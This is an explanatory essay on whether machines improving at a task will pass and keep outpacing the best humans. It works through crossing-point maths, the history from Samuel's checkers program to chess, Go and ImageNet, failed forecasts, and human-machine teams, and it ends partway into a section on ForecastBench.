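# Extrapolating machine progress beyond human expert level

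## The argument and what it assumes

Extrapolating machine progress beyond human expert level means observing that machines have steadily improved at some task while the best humans have hardly improved over the same years, and concluding that the machines will overtake those humans and keep improving. Versions of the idea go back to the early 1950s, and it is still being discussed at the companies that build AI. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) ask whether progress will soon level off near human intelligence or lead to systems that outdo whole organisations of people. They think nobody can yet give a definitive answer about the shape of the trend.

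Expert level here means the measured performance of the best or near-best humans on a stated task. The human baseline is the human score used in a comparison. It may come from champions, ordinary professionals, or whoever was available to take the test, so it may not be at expert level.

### The inference in four premises

Written out, the reasoning runs like this:

1. On a stated task, machines' scores have risen steadily for years.
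2. The best humans' scores on that task, by the same measure, have stayed roughly level.
3. Whatever caused the machines' rise will keep operating.
4. Nothing in the task, or in the way the machines learn it, stops the rise at or below expert level.

Conclusion: machines will pass the best humans and go on improving at about the same rate.

Premises 1 and 2 usually come with a chart, but the argument depends mostly on premises 3 and 4, which usually go unstated. They matter because a machine curve that is about to flatten just below the human line can look exactly like one that is about to cross it.

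The conclusion combines three claims that people often conflate, which are that machines will overtake the best humans, that they will keep improving afterward, and that they will do so at a constant rate. Overtaking requires only that machine performance keep rising until it passes that of the best humans, even if it then stops. Continued improvement requires that the task leave room above the best humans and that the machine have some way of reaching it. A constant rate also requires that each further step take no more resources than the last, or that the available resources grow fast enough to cover the difference. A machine's victory over a champion shows that it has overtaken humans at that task, but it is weak evidence about how much better the machine will get and weaker evidence about how fast.

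### The crossing point

The simplest model gives the machine a straight line and the humans a flat one. Let the machine score a today and gain b points a year, so that it stands at a + bt after t years, and let the human score be a constant H. The lines meet when a + bt = H, so the crossing point is

t = (H − a) / b.

A machine that scores 60 and gains 5 points a year reaches a human baseline of 90 in six years. The date is sensitive to small changes in these numbers. At 4 points a year, it takes seven and a half years. If the organisers tested ordinary professionals and champions would have scored 95, matching the champions takes seven years even at the original rate. The linear extrapolation also has no ceiling, so on a test with a maximum of 100, it reaches the maximum after eight years and then predicts impossible scores.

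Many tests count mistakes instead, and errors often shrink by a fixed proportion in each period. Suppose a machine gets 20% of cases wrong, humans get 5% wrong, and the machine's error rate halves every two years. The machine's error rate falls to 10% after two years and matches the human rate after four (20% × 2^(−t/2) = 5% at t = 4). The straight-line formula still works if the score is the number of halvings. The machine needs two halvings and completes half of one each year, so it takes 2 / 0.5 = 4 years.

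Someone who saw only the first two years and drew a straight line through the raw percentages would see error falling by 5 points a year. The line would reach human level after three years and zero error after four, when the halving machine has only just reached human level.

Progress at "the same rate" can mean that the machine's error keeps halving or that it keeps gaining the same number of correct answers. In the two years after the crossing, the error halves from 5% to 2.5%, as it did in every earlier two-year period, but the gain is only two and a half extra correct answers per hundred cases, compared with ten in the first two years. Ed Felten used this model of a flat human error rate and an exponentially falling machine error rate in a 2018 post on Freedom to Tinker, a technology-policy blog, where he argued that most of the practical benefit arrives soon after the crossing.

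### Scales of skill

An error rate is the share of cases that a person or machine gets wrong. It cannot fall below zero, and often it cannot reach zero, because the available information does not determine the right answer in every case. The error that no predictor can remove is called the irreducible error.

Competitive games have no answer key, so a player's strength has to come from results against other players. The Elo rating does this with a scale on which only differences matter. If player A has rating R_A and player B has R_B, A's expected score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth a half, is

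E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A player 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76 points per game. The formula sets no upper limit on ratings, but the expected score cannot exceed 1. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives only 0.99. A machine could therefore gain rating at a steady pace while its later gains barely showed in its results against any fixed human opponent.

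The usual measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose that, given all the information anyone could have, each event in some class has an 80% chance of happening. The best possible forecaster then says 80% each time and averages 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. A machine could therefore improve on human experts by at most 0.01 if they already score 0.17 on those events, but by as much as 0.07 if they score 0.23.

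### Two ways to learn

How the machine acquires its skill matters for premise 4. In imitation learning, a system learns to match what its teachers did or would do. A teacher is any human whose examples, labels or judgments go into the training. The worry is that even a perfect copy of the teachers would perform only at their level.

In reinforcement learning, a system makes its own attempts at a task, receives a reward based on how they turn out, and shifts towards whatever earned more. When the reward comes from an automatic check, such as the result of a game, the system can improve at the task even if no human is good at it.

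### Early versions of the argument

The forecast that machines would surpass humans came before anyone had a trend to extrapolate. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) expected that once machines began to think, they would probably outstrip human powers before long. His reasons were general ones, that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other.

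Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a computer could learn to play better checkers than the person who programmed it in 8 or 10 hours of machine playing time. His program looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features, such as piece advantage and mobility. Samuel supplied the rules, a sense of direction and a list of candidate features, but not the right weights, because he did not know them.

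The program found weights by playing against itself. One version, Alpha, adjusted its weights to shrink the gap between its score for a position and the score that a later look-ahead produced. A second version, Beta, kept its weights fixed during each game and copied Alpha's when Alpha did well enough. Over a first series of 28 games, play improved erratically from extremely poor to what observers described as better than average. After some repairs, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6 of the first 28 games in a new series.

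Samuel's checkers program is the founding example of a machine that surpassed its maker, but the achievement was more modest than its reputation suggests, because many players were still better than the program. The main text of the paper relies on the opinions of people who had played it (some fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable") and reports no match between the program and Samuel. He rated another version, which learned by storing positions, as a somewhat better-than-average novice and definitely not an expert. The sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reports that the program played much better but still could not outplay checker masters.

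Samuel did not expect a constant rate either. He wrote that it should become harder and harder for Alpha to improve, and that the search for better weights could get stuck at a point where any small change made the play worse. The list of features was a further limit. Checker experts appeared to use concepts that he could not define well enough to program, and changing the weights cannot add a concept missing from the list.

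The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone put into it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He held that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". His evidence was the checkers program, which after 10 to 20 hours was markedly better than its programmer, though clumsy in the end game. He also noted that a machine that does not exceed human intelligence in any respect may still outperform humans at a task by being faster and more precise.

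Wiener saw no specific foreseeable limit for machines, but he expected that for a long time there would be some level at which the brain did better, even as that level rose. Friends of his thought a machine would play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years, but he declined to give a date himself.

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, added a mechanism. The statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones in turn, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This is a different argument from trend extrapolation, though people often treat the two as one. Good's reasoning starts with a machine that has already overtaken everybody and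 explains why improvement would then continue. It gives no help in showing that a rising curve will reach the human line in the first place. (Good expected the machine by 2000.)

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) divides the argument into three premises: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human (equivalence); it will soon lead to AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human (extension); and that will soon lead to AI far beyond any human (amplification). Extension matters most here. Chalmers bases it on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. If AI arrives by such a method, he argues, people will soon improve the method and get AI more intelligent than any human.

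Given the definition, the later steps follow almost automatically, so the argument depends mainly on whether the method is in fact extendible. Chalmers thinks ordinary programming, machine learning and artificial evolution all qualify. Biological reproduction, the standard way of making human-level intelligence, does not obviously qualify. Nor does brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a particular brain, since past a certain point making the copy more faithful does not make it more intelligent. This should concern anyone who extrapolates from systems that learn by imitation, because emulation is the most complete form of imitation, and on Chalmers's account exceeding the original requires some other method.

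The definition of an extendible method also doesn't specify how far a method that "can easily be improved" can be improved. The distance from an average person to the most intelligent one may be large, and an extendible method could stop improving somewhere in between. Chalmers considers two related objections, that humans may be at or near a limit of possible intelligence, and that their ability to create intelligence may stop at just the human level. He finds neither very plausible, and remarks that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach an upper bound recently. That seems right about intelligence in general, but less so about a single task with a fixed answer key, where the best possible score can be quite close to what experts already achieve.

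Chalmers takes diminishing returns more seriously. In his illustration, a 10% gain in intelligence produces only a 5% gain in the next generation of machines, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is better than the last, but the gains compound to only about 21% in total, however many generations follow. Chalmers leans towards expecting proportionate or larger gains. He also cautions that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, as the error-rate example illustrated.

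### What has to hold

The inference needs a sound record of past cases. Contests that machines won are easier to remember than trends that stalled short of human level, so a list of famous victories will overstate how often a rising trend passes that level. Chalmers observes that throughout AI's history, the pioneers of each new method have made optimistic predictions, and disappointment has followed each time.

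The argument assumes that the human baseline, H, is constant, but people improve as they train, adopt new tools and learn from the machines. Choosing different people or test conditions also changes H, even if nobody has improved.

The argument assumes that a learner can become better than its teachers. Samuel's checkers program surpassed him because it could correct its weights from the games it played, without his help. A system that only copies its teachers needs some other way to surpass them.

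The argument assumes that performance better than an expert's is possible on the task, and that the test can measure it. A machine can overtake experts even if there is only a little room above them. Continued improvement requires more room, and improvement at a constant rate requires a limit far enough away that it does not yet slow progress.

The argument assumes that the inputs keep growing. Computing power, data, money and better algorithms drive the machine's curve, and they are the "causes" of premise 3. Genewein and colleagues point out that if returns diminish, linear gains in capability could require exponential growth in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. In that case, if the inputs levelled off, the gains would nearly stop.

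The argument also assumes that the forecaster has chosen the right curve. A straight line, an exponential and an S-curve (growth that speeds up and then slows towards a ceiling) can all fit the same early scores about equally well, but their predictions differ most for the years beyond the data, which are the years being forecast.

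## What happened when earlier trends reached the best humans

Chess has the longest measured record of a machine skill rising from beginner level to well past the best humans. The earliest figures are the shakiest. Moravec (1998), in *Figure from ROBOT*, drew a curve that starts in 1956 at an Elo rating of 800, roughly a human beginner. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes its starting point from Moravec, with a warning that he seems to give no source. (AI Impacts is a research project that collects evidence about the pace of AI.)

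Later decades are better documented. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) give ratings up to their own machine, Deep Thought, in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* covers matches up to 2015. CCRL (2026), a group of testers who play chess programs against each other, covers current engines.

| Year | Machine | Elo rating | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | about 800 | AI Impacts |
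| 1966 | MacHack-6 | about 1500 | Hsu and colleagues |
| 1979 | Chess 4 series | 2000 | Hsu and colleagues |
| 1983 | Belle | 2200 | Hsu and colleagues |
| 1988 | Hitech | 2400 | Regan |
| 1990 | Deep Thought | 2552 | Hsu and colleagues |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | about 2850, judged from its moves | Regan |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 | AI Impacts |
| 2020 | Best engine on the Swedish list | 3558 | AI Impacts |
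| 2026 | Stockfish 17.1 | 3792 | CCRL |

The highest human rating on record is 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in May 2014.

### Who extrapolated the chess curve

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecast of when a computer would become world chess champion, but accounts of it disagree about the date. *Chronology*, a timeline from his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, gives 2000. In *The virtual book revisited*, a column he published in 1993 and reposted in 2024, he wrote "by the end of the decade" and noted that the best machine's rating had risen from 2400 to 2600, while the champion's was 2800. The Christian Science Monitor's 1999 article *'Human' machines* gives his date as 1998. A computer beat the champion in 1997, so his forecast was too cautious by three years according to his own timeline and by one year according to the newspaper.

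Hsu and colleagues made a bolder forecast, based on how search depth affected playing strength. Programmers in the 1970s had found that each extra ply of look-ahead (one move by one player) added about 200 rating points. With the pruning methods of the day, one more ply meant examining about six times as many positions. The team planned to go from 750,000 positions a second to about a billion. That increase, a factor of roughly 1,300, would allow four more plies (6⁴ ≈ 1,300) and add about 800 points. Deep Thought was playing at just over 2600, so the projected rating was 3400. They expected the new machine to beat the world champion "perhaps as soon as 1992".

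Hans Berliner, whose group had built Hitech, drew the opposite conclusion from much the same evidence in the same year. His group's experiments, in which programs played against copies of themselves, suggested that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Berliner and his colleagues also complained that such projections had repeatedly overestimated the gains. Earlier experiments gave this some support. Regan recounts that Ken Thompson had measured the 200 points per ply on his machine Belle, and that a follow-up experiment with Joe Condon found diminishing returns beyond seven plies.

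The performance of Deep Blue, which came out of Hsu's project, fell between the two forecasts. The machine beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997, five years later than its designers had hoped and at a playing strength far below 3400. The designers correctly predicted that it would overtake the champion but badly overestimated how fast it would improve.

### The 1997 match and after

Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in 1997, but six games are weak evidence of who was stronger. Regan estimated both players' strength by comparing their moves with the choices of a later, stronger engine. He put Deep Blue at about 2850 in 1997, give or take 190 points, and at about 2915 in 1996, so it may well have been just as strong in the year it lost to Kasparov by 4 to 2. He put Kasparov near 2600 in both matches, far below Kasparov's peak official rating of 2851.

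Results stayed mixed for several years. Vladimir Kramnik drew a match with Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew two matches with engines in 2003. Then Hydra beat the grandmaster Michael Adams 5½ to ½ in 2005, and Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4 to 2 in 2006. AI Impacts dates superhuman chess to 2006, when Rybka's rating on the Swedish computer chess list passed the highest human rating.

That makes about 49 years from beginner level to superhuman level. AI Impacts then gives about 11 years from there to the best level at the time of writing, but its dates, 2006 and July 2020, are 14 years apart, and it says "at least 14" elsewhere on the page. By these ratings, machines gained about 43 points a year while passing through the human range and about 47 a year afterwards. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* also treats the rise in ratings as linear. It reports one notable jump, in 2008, which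 equaled four years of normal progress and was partly due to new hardware. Regan thinks the gains flatten over time, but his method distinguishes poorly between engines rated above about 3000, where the flattening would have to appear.

Stockfish's rating of 3792 is some 900 points above Carlsen's record, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because games between engines don't connect to the human rating pool. Ratings also differ a lot between lists. Banks, in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (18th July)*, rates Stockfish 18 at 3827 in one chess variant with altered starting positions, while *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (28th February)* (2026) rates the same engine at 4103 in another. Engines are certainly far stronger than any human, but the size of the gap in points depends mostly on how the lists set their scales.

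### Hardware and software

Moravec attributes the rise in machine ratings up to 1997 mainly to a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore. That is about 23 doublings. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, estimates a gain of 30 to 60 Elo points per doubling of hardware, so 23 doublings would account for about 700 to 1,400 of the 1,900 points between Moravec's first machine and Deep Blue. This is a rough estimate, and it probably overstates hardware's contribution, since some of the extra search came from better programs.

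Other estimates also attribute a large share of progress to software. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware, or a third to a half of the total. *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports a test of more recent chess engines, in which a 2013 version of Stockfish ran with eight times the computing power, roughly the increase that eight years of progress in affordable processors had provided. The extra computing power closed 30 to 50% of the gap to the 2021 version, depending on the estimate of the gap, and software accounts for the other 50 to 70%. Regan mentions an experiment in which an engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine running on hardware fifty times faster.

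The straight line on the chart required computing power to keep multiplying and programmers to keep improving on the search methods of 1957.

### Go and image classification

According to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to superhuman level. The first Go program dates from 1968, programs were better than human beginners by 1987, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. Programs took another three years to reach the best level at the time Grace was writing.

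The most dramatic progress in computer Go came late. In 1997, the best program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone handicap (Alexander, 2017, *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*). In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a multiple world champion, 4 to 1. In October 2017, DeepMind described a version trained only by self-play, which won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie.

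Machines crossed the human range faster in image classification. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and in the usual test a system makes five guesses at what each image shows and gets credit if any guess matches the label. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) tested five untrained people, whose median error rate was 19%. For trained humans, it used the better of two annotators who had studied the categories, whose error rate was 5.1% on 1,500 images. The winning system in the annual contest had an error rate of 28.2% in 2010 and 15.3% in 2012, and in 2015 a system reached 4.5%. Machines took three years to get from untrained to trained human level, and over the next five years they kept improving, but more slowly.

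One annotator's performance is weak evidence of the best humans can do. AI Impacts says that nobody knows how well highly talented and trained people could do at this task, since hardly anyone practises it. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* defines a beginner as making twice the human error rate and a superhuman system as making half of it. With these definitions, it finds that progress from beginner to average took two years, and progress from average to superhuman took two more.

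The intervals after machines passed the best humans (11 or 14 years in chess, three in Go, five for ImageNet) are lower limits on how long improvement can last, because they end in 2020, when AI Impacts compiled its figures.

### How wide is the human range?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that people wrongly picture a mouse, a chimpanzee, an ordinary person and Einstein as roughly evenly spaced on the scale of intelligence. He says that by almost any objective measure, the gap from mouse to chimpanzee is immense and the gap from the ordinary person to Einstein is trivial. In Alexander's illustration, an AI that reaches the mouse's level in 2020 and the chimpanzee's in 2030 might reach the ordinary person's on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day.

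In several games, by contrast, programs moved slowly through the range of human skill. Grace notes that chess programs spent about four decades beating increasingly good humans, that backgammon took about two, and that translation and driving also seemed to be progressing gradually through the human range. By the dates in *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, programs for limit hold 'em poker took 18 years to go from better than average to unbeatable.

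Grace doesn't claim that general AI must be equally slow. Chess engines gain 30 to 60 rating points per doubling of hardware, while she estimates very roughly that human brains would gain about 300 per doubling in size. She starts from a correlation of about a third between brain size and intelligence. Doubling brain size is an increase of about seven standard deviations, which would correspond to about two standard deviations of intelligence, and she uses a chess author's guess to convert that into rating points. Every step is weak, as she says, and the calculation extends a pattern found among ordinary brains to brains far larger than any person has. But if it is even roughly right, an AI that worked like a brain could cross the human range much faster than a chess engine did.

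Alexander found both Yudkowsky's argument and Grace's data convincing, and tried several ways to reconcile them. Grace suggests that harmful mutations keep human ability varied, so the spread among people is little evidence of how hard it is to build a better mind. A machine that gets worse when a random part breaks may still be hard to improve. Alexander objects that the gap in intelligence between a mouse and an ordinary person is still much larger than the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein.

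He also considers that brains may be badly suited to chess. A child whose powerful gaming computer only runs *Minecraft* could build a calculator out of blocks in the game, but it would be very slow. Perhaps most people play chess in a similarly inefficient way, while champions have found a way to use more of the brain's computing power. But driving uses abilities that brains presumably do have built in, and in 2017 driverless cars seemed to him to have stalled between the worst human drivers and the best.

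Another possibility is that machines are far above humans at some parts of a task and far below at others, so that the average falls in the human range. Alexander accepts that this happens but finds it surprising that the average lands there so often. His last proposal, which he isn't confident in either, is that the human range really is enormous. Evolution made whales so large that most of the variation in animal size is among whales, and perhaps humans are to intelligence what whales are to size.

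I think the most useful contribution is a reader's comment under Grace's post, because it separates talent from training.

Yudkowsky's claim is about the distance between an ordinary mind and a brilliant one. Grace's data on skills may be weak evidence about that distance, because practice accounts for most of the gap between a novice and a grandmaster that machines took four decades to cross.

How long machines take to cross the range of human ability also depends on how fast they improve. A wide range takes decades at the pace of chess engines, but much less time at the pace of some recent AI progress. In the spring of 2025, Petrov and colleagues, in *Proof or Bluff?*, tested the leading AI models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, and nearly all of them averaged under 5%. In July, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International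 Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. When ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, was released in March 2025, AI systems scored in the low single digits and the average human test-taker scored about 60%. In February 2026, Google reported a score of 84.6% for its Gemini 3 Deep Think.

These cases fit Yudkowsky's view better than chess does, but a rise from zero to near the maximum on an olympiad paper does not span the human range. Most adults would also score zero, so the paper cannot measure progress until a system is already very good. A fairer starting point is 2021, when OpenAI introduced a set of grade-school word problems and its largest GPT-3 model failed most of them unless a second model checked the answers. Progress from there to an olympiad gold medal took about four years, which is a tenth of the time chess took but much longer than a day.

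### Does progress slow at the crossing?

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who co-founded Google Brain, writes in his handbook *Machine Learning Yearning* (2018) that progress usually slows once a system passes human level. While people are still better than the system, they can label more data for it, and they can study its mistakes to work out why a person would have got those cases right. Their score also gives developers a target by showing how much error is avoidable. These aids weaken once the system is better than people. In his lectures, Ng adds that human performance on tasks such as recognising images is often close to the best possible, which leaves little room for improvement.

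ImageNet fits this pattern, though less dramatically than the raw scores suggest. Error fell from 28.2% to 4.5% between 2010 and 2015, halving about every 1.9 years. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* reports a system with half the human error rate in 2017, or roughly 2.5%, which implies a halving time of about 2.4 years after machines passed human level. At that error rate, wrong labels in the test begin to affect the measured error.

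Chess and Go don't fit the general rule that progress slows past human level. Chess engines gained rating at about the same pace before and after passing the human record. In Go, DeepMind announced a gain of about 360 Elo points, equivalent to winning 89 games out of 100, five months after beating Ke Jie. The rules of both games determine who won, so people don't have to label the results, and neither game has an obvious limit just above the best human. Ng's reasons therefore hold up better than the general rule, since they imply a slowdown where people supply the answers or where the limit is close.

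### Forecasts that failed or came late

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Hospitals kept hiring radiologists, and the *New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since the forecast. Hinton told the paper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

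He has a better case if we consider only the reading of images. In a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women, published in 2023, breast screening with AI support found at least as many cancers as the standard method and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. But radiologists also examine patients, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis, and a curve of accuracy on scans doesn't measure any of those tasks.

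Driverless cars have repeatedly arrived later than predicted. In October 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but it did not. Waymo opened a service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to other cities. A 2025 study by Waymo's own researchers covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. By the company's figures, then, its cars are safer than the average driver in particular cities. That average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so the best drivers would be harder to beat.

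In speech recognition, whether machines had matched humans depended on which transcribers were tested. Microsoft claimed human parity in October 2016, with an error rate of 5.9% on a standard set of telephone conversations, the same as the professional transcribers it had tested. A few months later IBM measured more careful transcribers at 5.1%, which Microsoft matched in August 2017. By 2022 OpenAI's Whisper was within a fraction of a percentage point of human transcription services on a small set of recordings. Results for some speakers have been much worse. Koenecke and colleagues found in 2020 that five commercial systems had average error rates of 35% for Black Americans and 19% for white Americans.

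In March 2018, Microsoft also claimed human parity in translating news from Chinese to English. Its raters had judged sentences one at a time. Later that year, Läubli and colleagues showed professional translators whole documents, and the translators clearly preferred the human versions, because errors in consistency and reference only show up across sentences. Language models have since become the dominant approach, but the organisers of the main annual translation contest subtitled their 2024 report "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet".

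Sceptics have also been wrong. In January 1988 a reporter asked Kasparov whether a computer could beat a grandmaster before 2000, and he answered "No way". Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later.

### Which trends get remembered

The crossing times above cover only skills where machines have already surpassed humans. According to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, the project began when AI Impacts asked how long machines had taken on skills where they "have surpassed humans". This leaves out skills such as handling physical objects, where the same work rates machines below humans except at specific tasks. It also makes the typical crossing look faster than it is, because the slow ones are still under way.

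A commenter on Alexander's post pointed out a related bias. People arrange contests between humans and machines only where both have a chance, so nobody holds a match in compiling spreadsheets or charming voters. This could explain part of Alexander's puzzle about why machines so often seem to be in the human range, because that is when people measure them.

Forecasters also benefit when people cite only the predictions that came true. The Christian Science Monitor told its readers to take Kurzweil very seriously, and cited chess and the worldwide information network among the things he had foreseen. A better test is to check a list of predictions written in advance, such as Kurzweil's 1990 chronology. It predicted a computer chess champion in 2000, and, in the early 2000s, telephones that translate between two speakers and a "cybernetic chauffeur" that drives the car from one place to another.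 Samsung put live translation of calls on a mainstream phone in January 2024, and Waymo's cars still serve only certain areas. The chess forecast was three years too late, and the other two were about twenty years too early.

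## Whether the human comparison stands still

The argument's second premise is that the best humans' scores have stayed roughly level. A chart can show a flat human line for different reasons. Researchers may have tested people repeatedly and found no improvement. People may have improved in ways the measure can't register. Or someone may have tested a group of people once, and whoever drew the chart extended their score across later years.

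Only repeated testing with a suitable measure supports the premise that human performance stands still. Elo ratings can fail to show improvement, because they don't have to change if everyone in a pool improves equally. Many AI tests use a human score that nobody has updated. The best-documented case is a forecasting test whose human panel answered its questions in July 2024.

A rising human line delays the crossing point. If the humans gain h points a year while the machine gains b, the gap closes at b − h points a year, and the formula becomes

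t = (H − a) / (b − h).

A machine that scores 60 and gains 5 points a year reaches a fixed human baseline of 90 in six years. If humans gain 1 point a year, the machine takes seven and a half years, and if they gain 5, it never catches up. A rising human baseline therefore only slightly weakens the argument, provided that humans improve much more slowly than the machine.

### Human gains in chess and Go

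In chess, h is small. Bobby Fischer's rating peaked at 2785 in 1972, and Carlsen's record 42 years later was 97 points higher, a rise of about 2.3 points a year. Machines gained 43 points a year, so human progress made the wait only about 6% longer.

Higher ratings alone don't prove that human players improved, since the rating scale might have drifted. Regan and Guy Haworth checked this in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011) by judging large sets of tournament games much as Regan judged the Deep Blue matches. They found that players with a given rating made moves of about the same quality in different decades, with little or no rating inflation. On that evidence, today's best players have higher ratings because they play better.

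A 2020 study of ageing and mental performance by Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners covers a longer period. They compared some 1.6 million moves from more than 24,000 professional games, played over 125 years, with an engine's choices. Players of a given age matched the engine more closely in later years, especially from the 1990s, when chess software was spreading. The timing suggests that machines were partly responsible, though professional training and databases of old games were improving in the same years.

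Go offers a cleaner before-and-after comparison because strong programs arrived suddenly. Shin, Kim, van Opheusden and Griffiths (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the move the program rated best, and they counted a smaller difference as a better decision.

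The professionals' decisions became significantly better after AlphaGo's victories. Players also made more moves that nobody had made before in the same situation, and these new moves became associated with better decisions. Choi, Kang, Kim and Kim separately studied about 750,000 moves from 2015 to 2019 and found that once professionals could train with such programs, they made fewer errors and their worst errors were smaller. Younger players gained more than older ones.

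Both Go studies are weak in one respect as measures of skill, because a player who memorises the openings a program plays most often will score well when a similar program grades the moves, even without understanding the position any better. Memorising openings does help to win games, but it may not improve play in the rest of the game.

Neither study expresses the human gain in rating points, so it is difficult to compare directly with the machines' gain. But there is indirect evidence that the programs improved much more than professionals did. In January 2018, Tencent's program Fine Art gave Ke Jie a two-stone head start and still beat him, even though he had had nearly two years to learn from AlphaGo's games.

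Humans can also learn where a machine is weak. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, one of the best Go programs. Researchers had trained a second program to find flaws in KataGo's play, and it discovered a way of encircling groups of stones that KataGo failed to detect. Pelrine learned the technique and used it without computer help during the games. He was no stronger against human opponents than before, but for a while a person's result against a superhuman program depended on whether they knew about the flaw.

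### Humans working with machines

If experts may use machines, the human score rises whenever the machines improve. Suppose an expert working with a machine always scores d points more than that machine alone. As long as d stays above zero, the machine never overtakes the pair, however fast it improves, though it would still overtake an unaided expert.

Chess players have tried this arrangement since 1998, when Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León with a computer at each player's side. The match ended 3–3. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers, so the computers seem to have removed most of his advantage, although two short matches are weak evidence.

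In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it using three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov later wrote that even Hydra, a machine built specially for chess, had been no match for a strong player with a laptop. He attributed the amateurs' success to their skill at directing the engines to positions that needed deeper study.

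It isn't clear when the human contribution stopped mattering in chess played with engines. The writer Kevin Kelly reported that teams of humans and engines won 53 games at a freestyle chess event in 2014, while engines alone won 42. Those totals are weak evidence without the number of games each side played. In correspondence chess, which allows engines, nearly all top-level games now end in draws. An expert may still understand something that the engine misses, but that understanding rarely changes a result.

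Research outside chess supports the same conclusion. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in a 2024 review and found that, on average, humans working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to help when the humans alone were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI alone was better. People apparently overrule a superior machine too often, or at the wrong moments. If that pattern is general, d shrinks as the machine's advantage over humans grows, and can turn negative.

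Until that happens, "human level" will still shift as people's tools improve. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a thousand dollars in ten years. Experts in the 2030s could therefore routinely use much of what only the richest laboratories can run now, so a comparison with "the best humans" has to state which tools those humans have.

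*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of work on machine forecasting, cites an experiment in which 991 people made predictions with help from an AI assistant. An assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, improved accuracy by 24 to 28% compared with a control group that had a weaker model. A version designed to be overconfident and neglect base rates also helped, so it's hard to say how much of the gain came from good advice and how much from being made to think longer about each question. The participants weren't elite forecasters, who may gain less.

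### How ForecastBench compares people and models

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that asks people and language models for the probabilities of future events. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the test. Nobody knows the answers when the forecasts come in, so a model can't have memorised them. The human baseline comes from superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasting.

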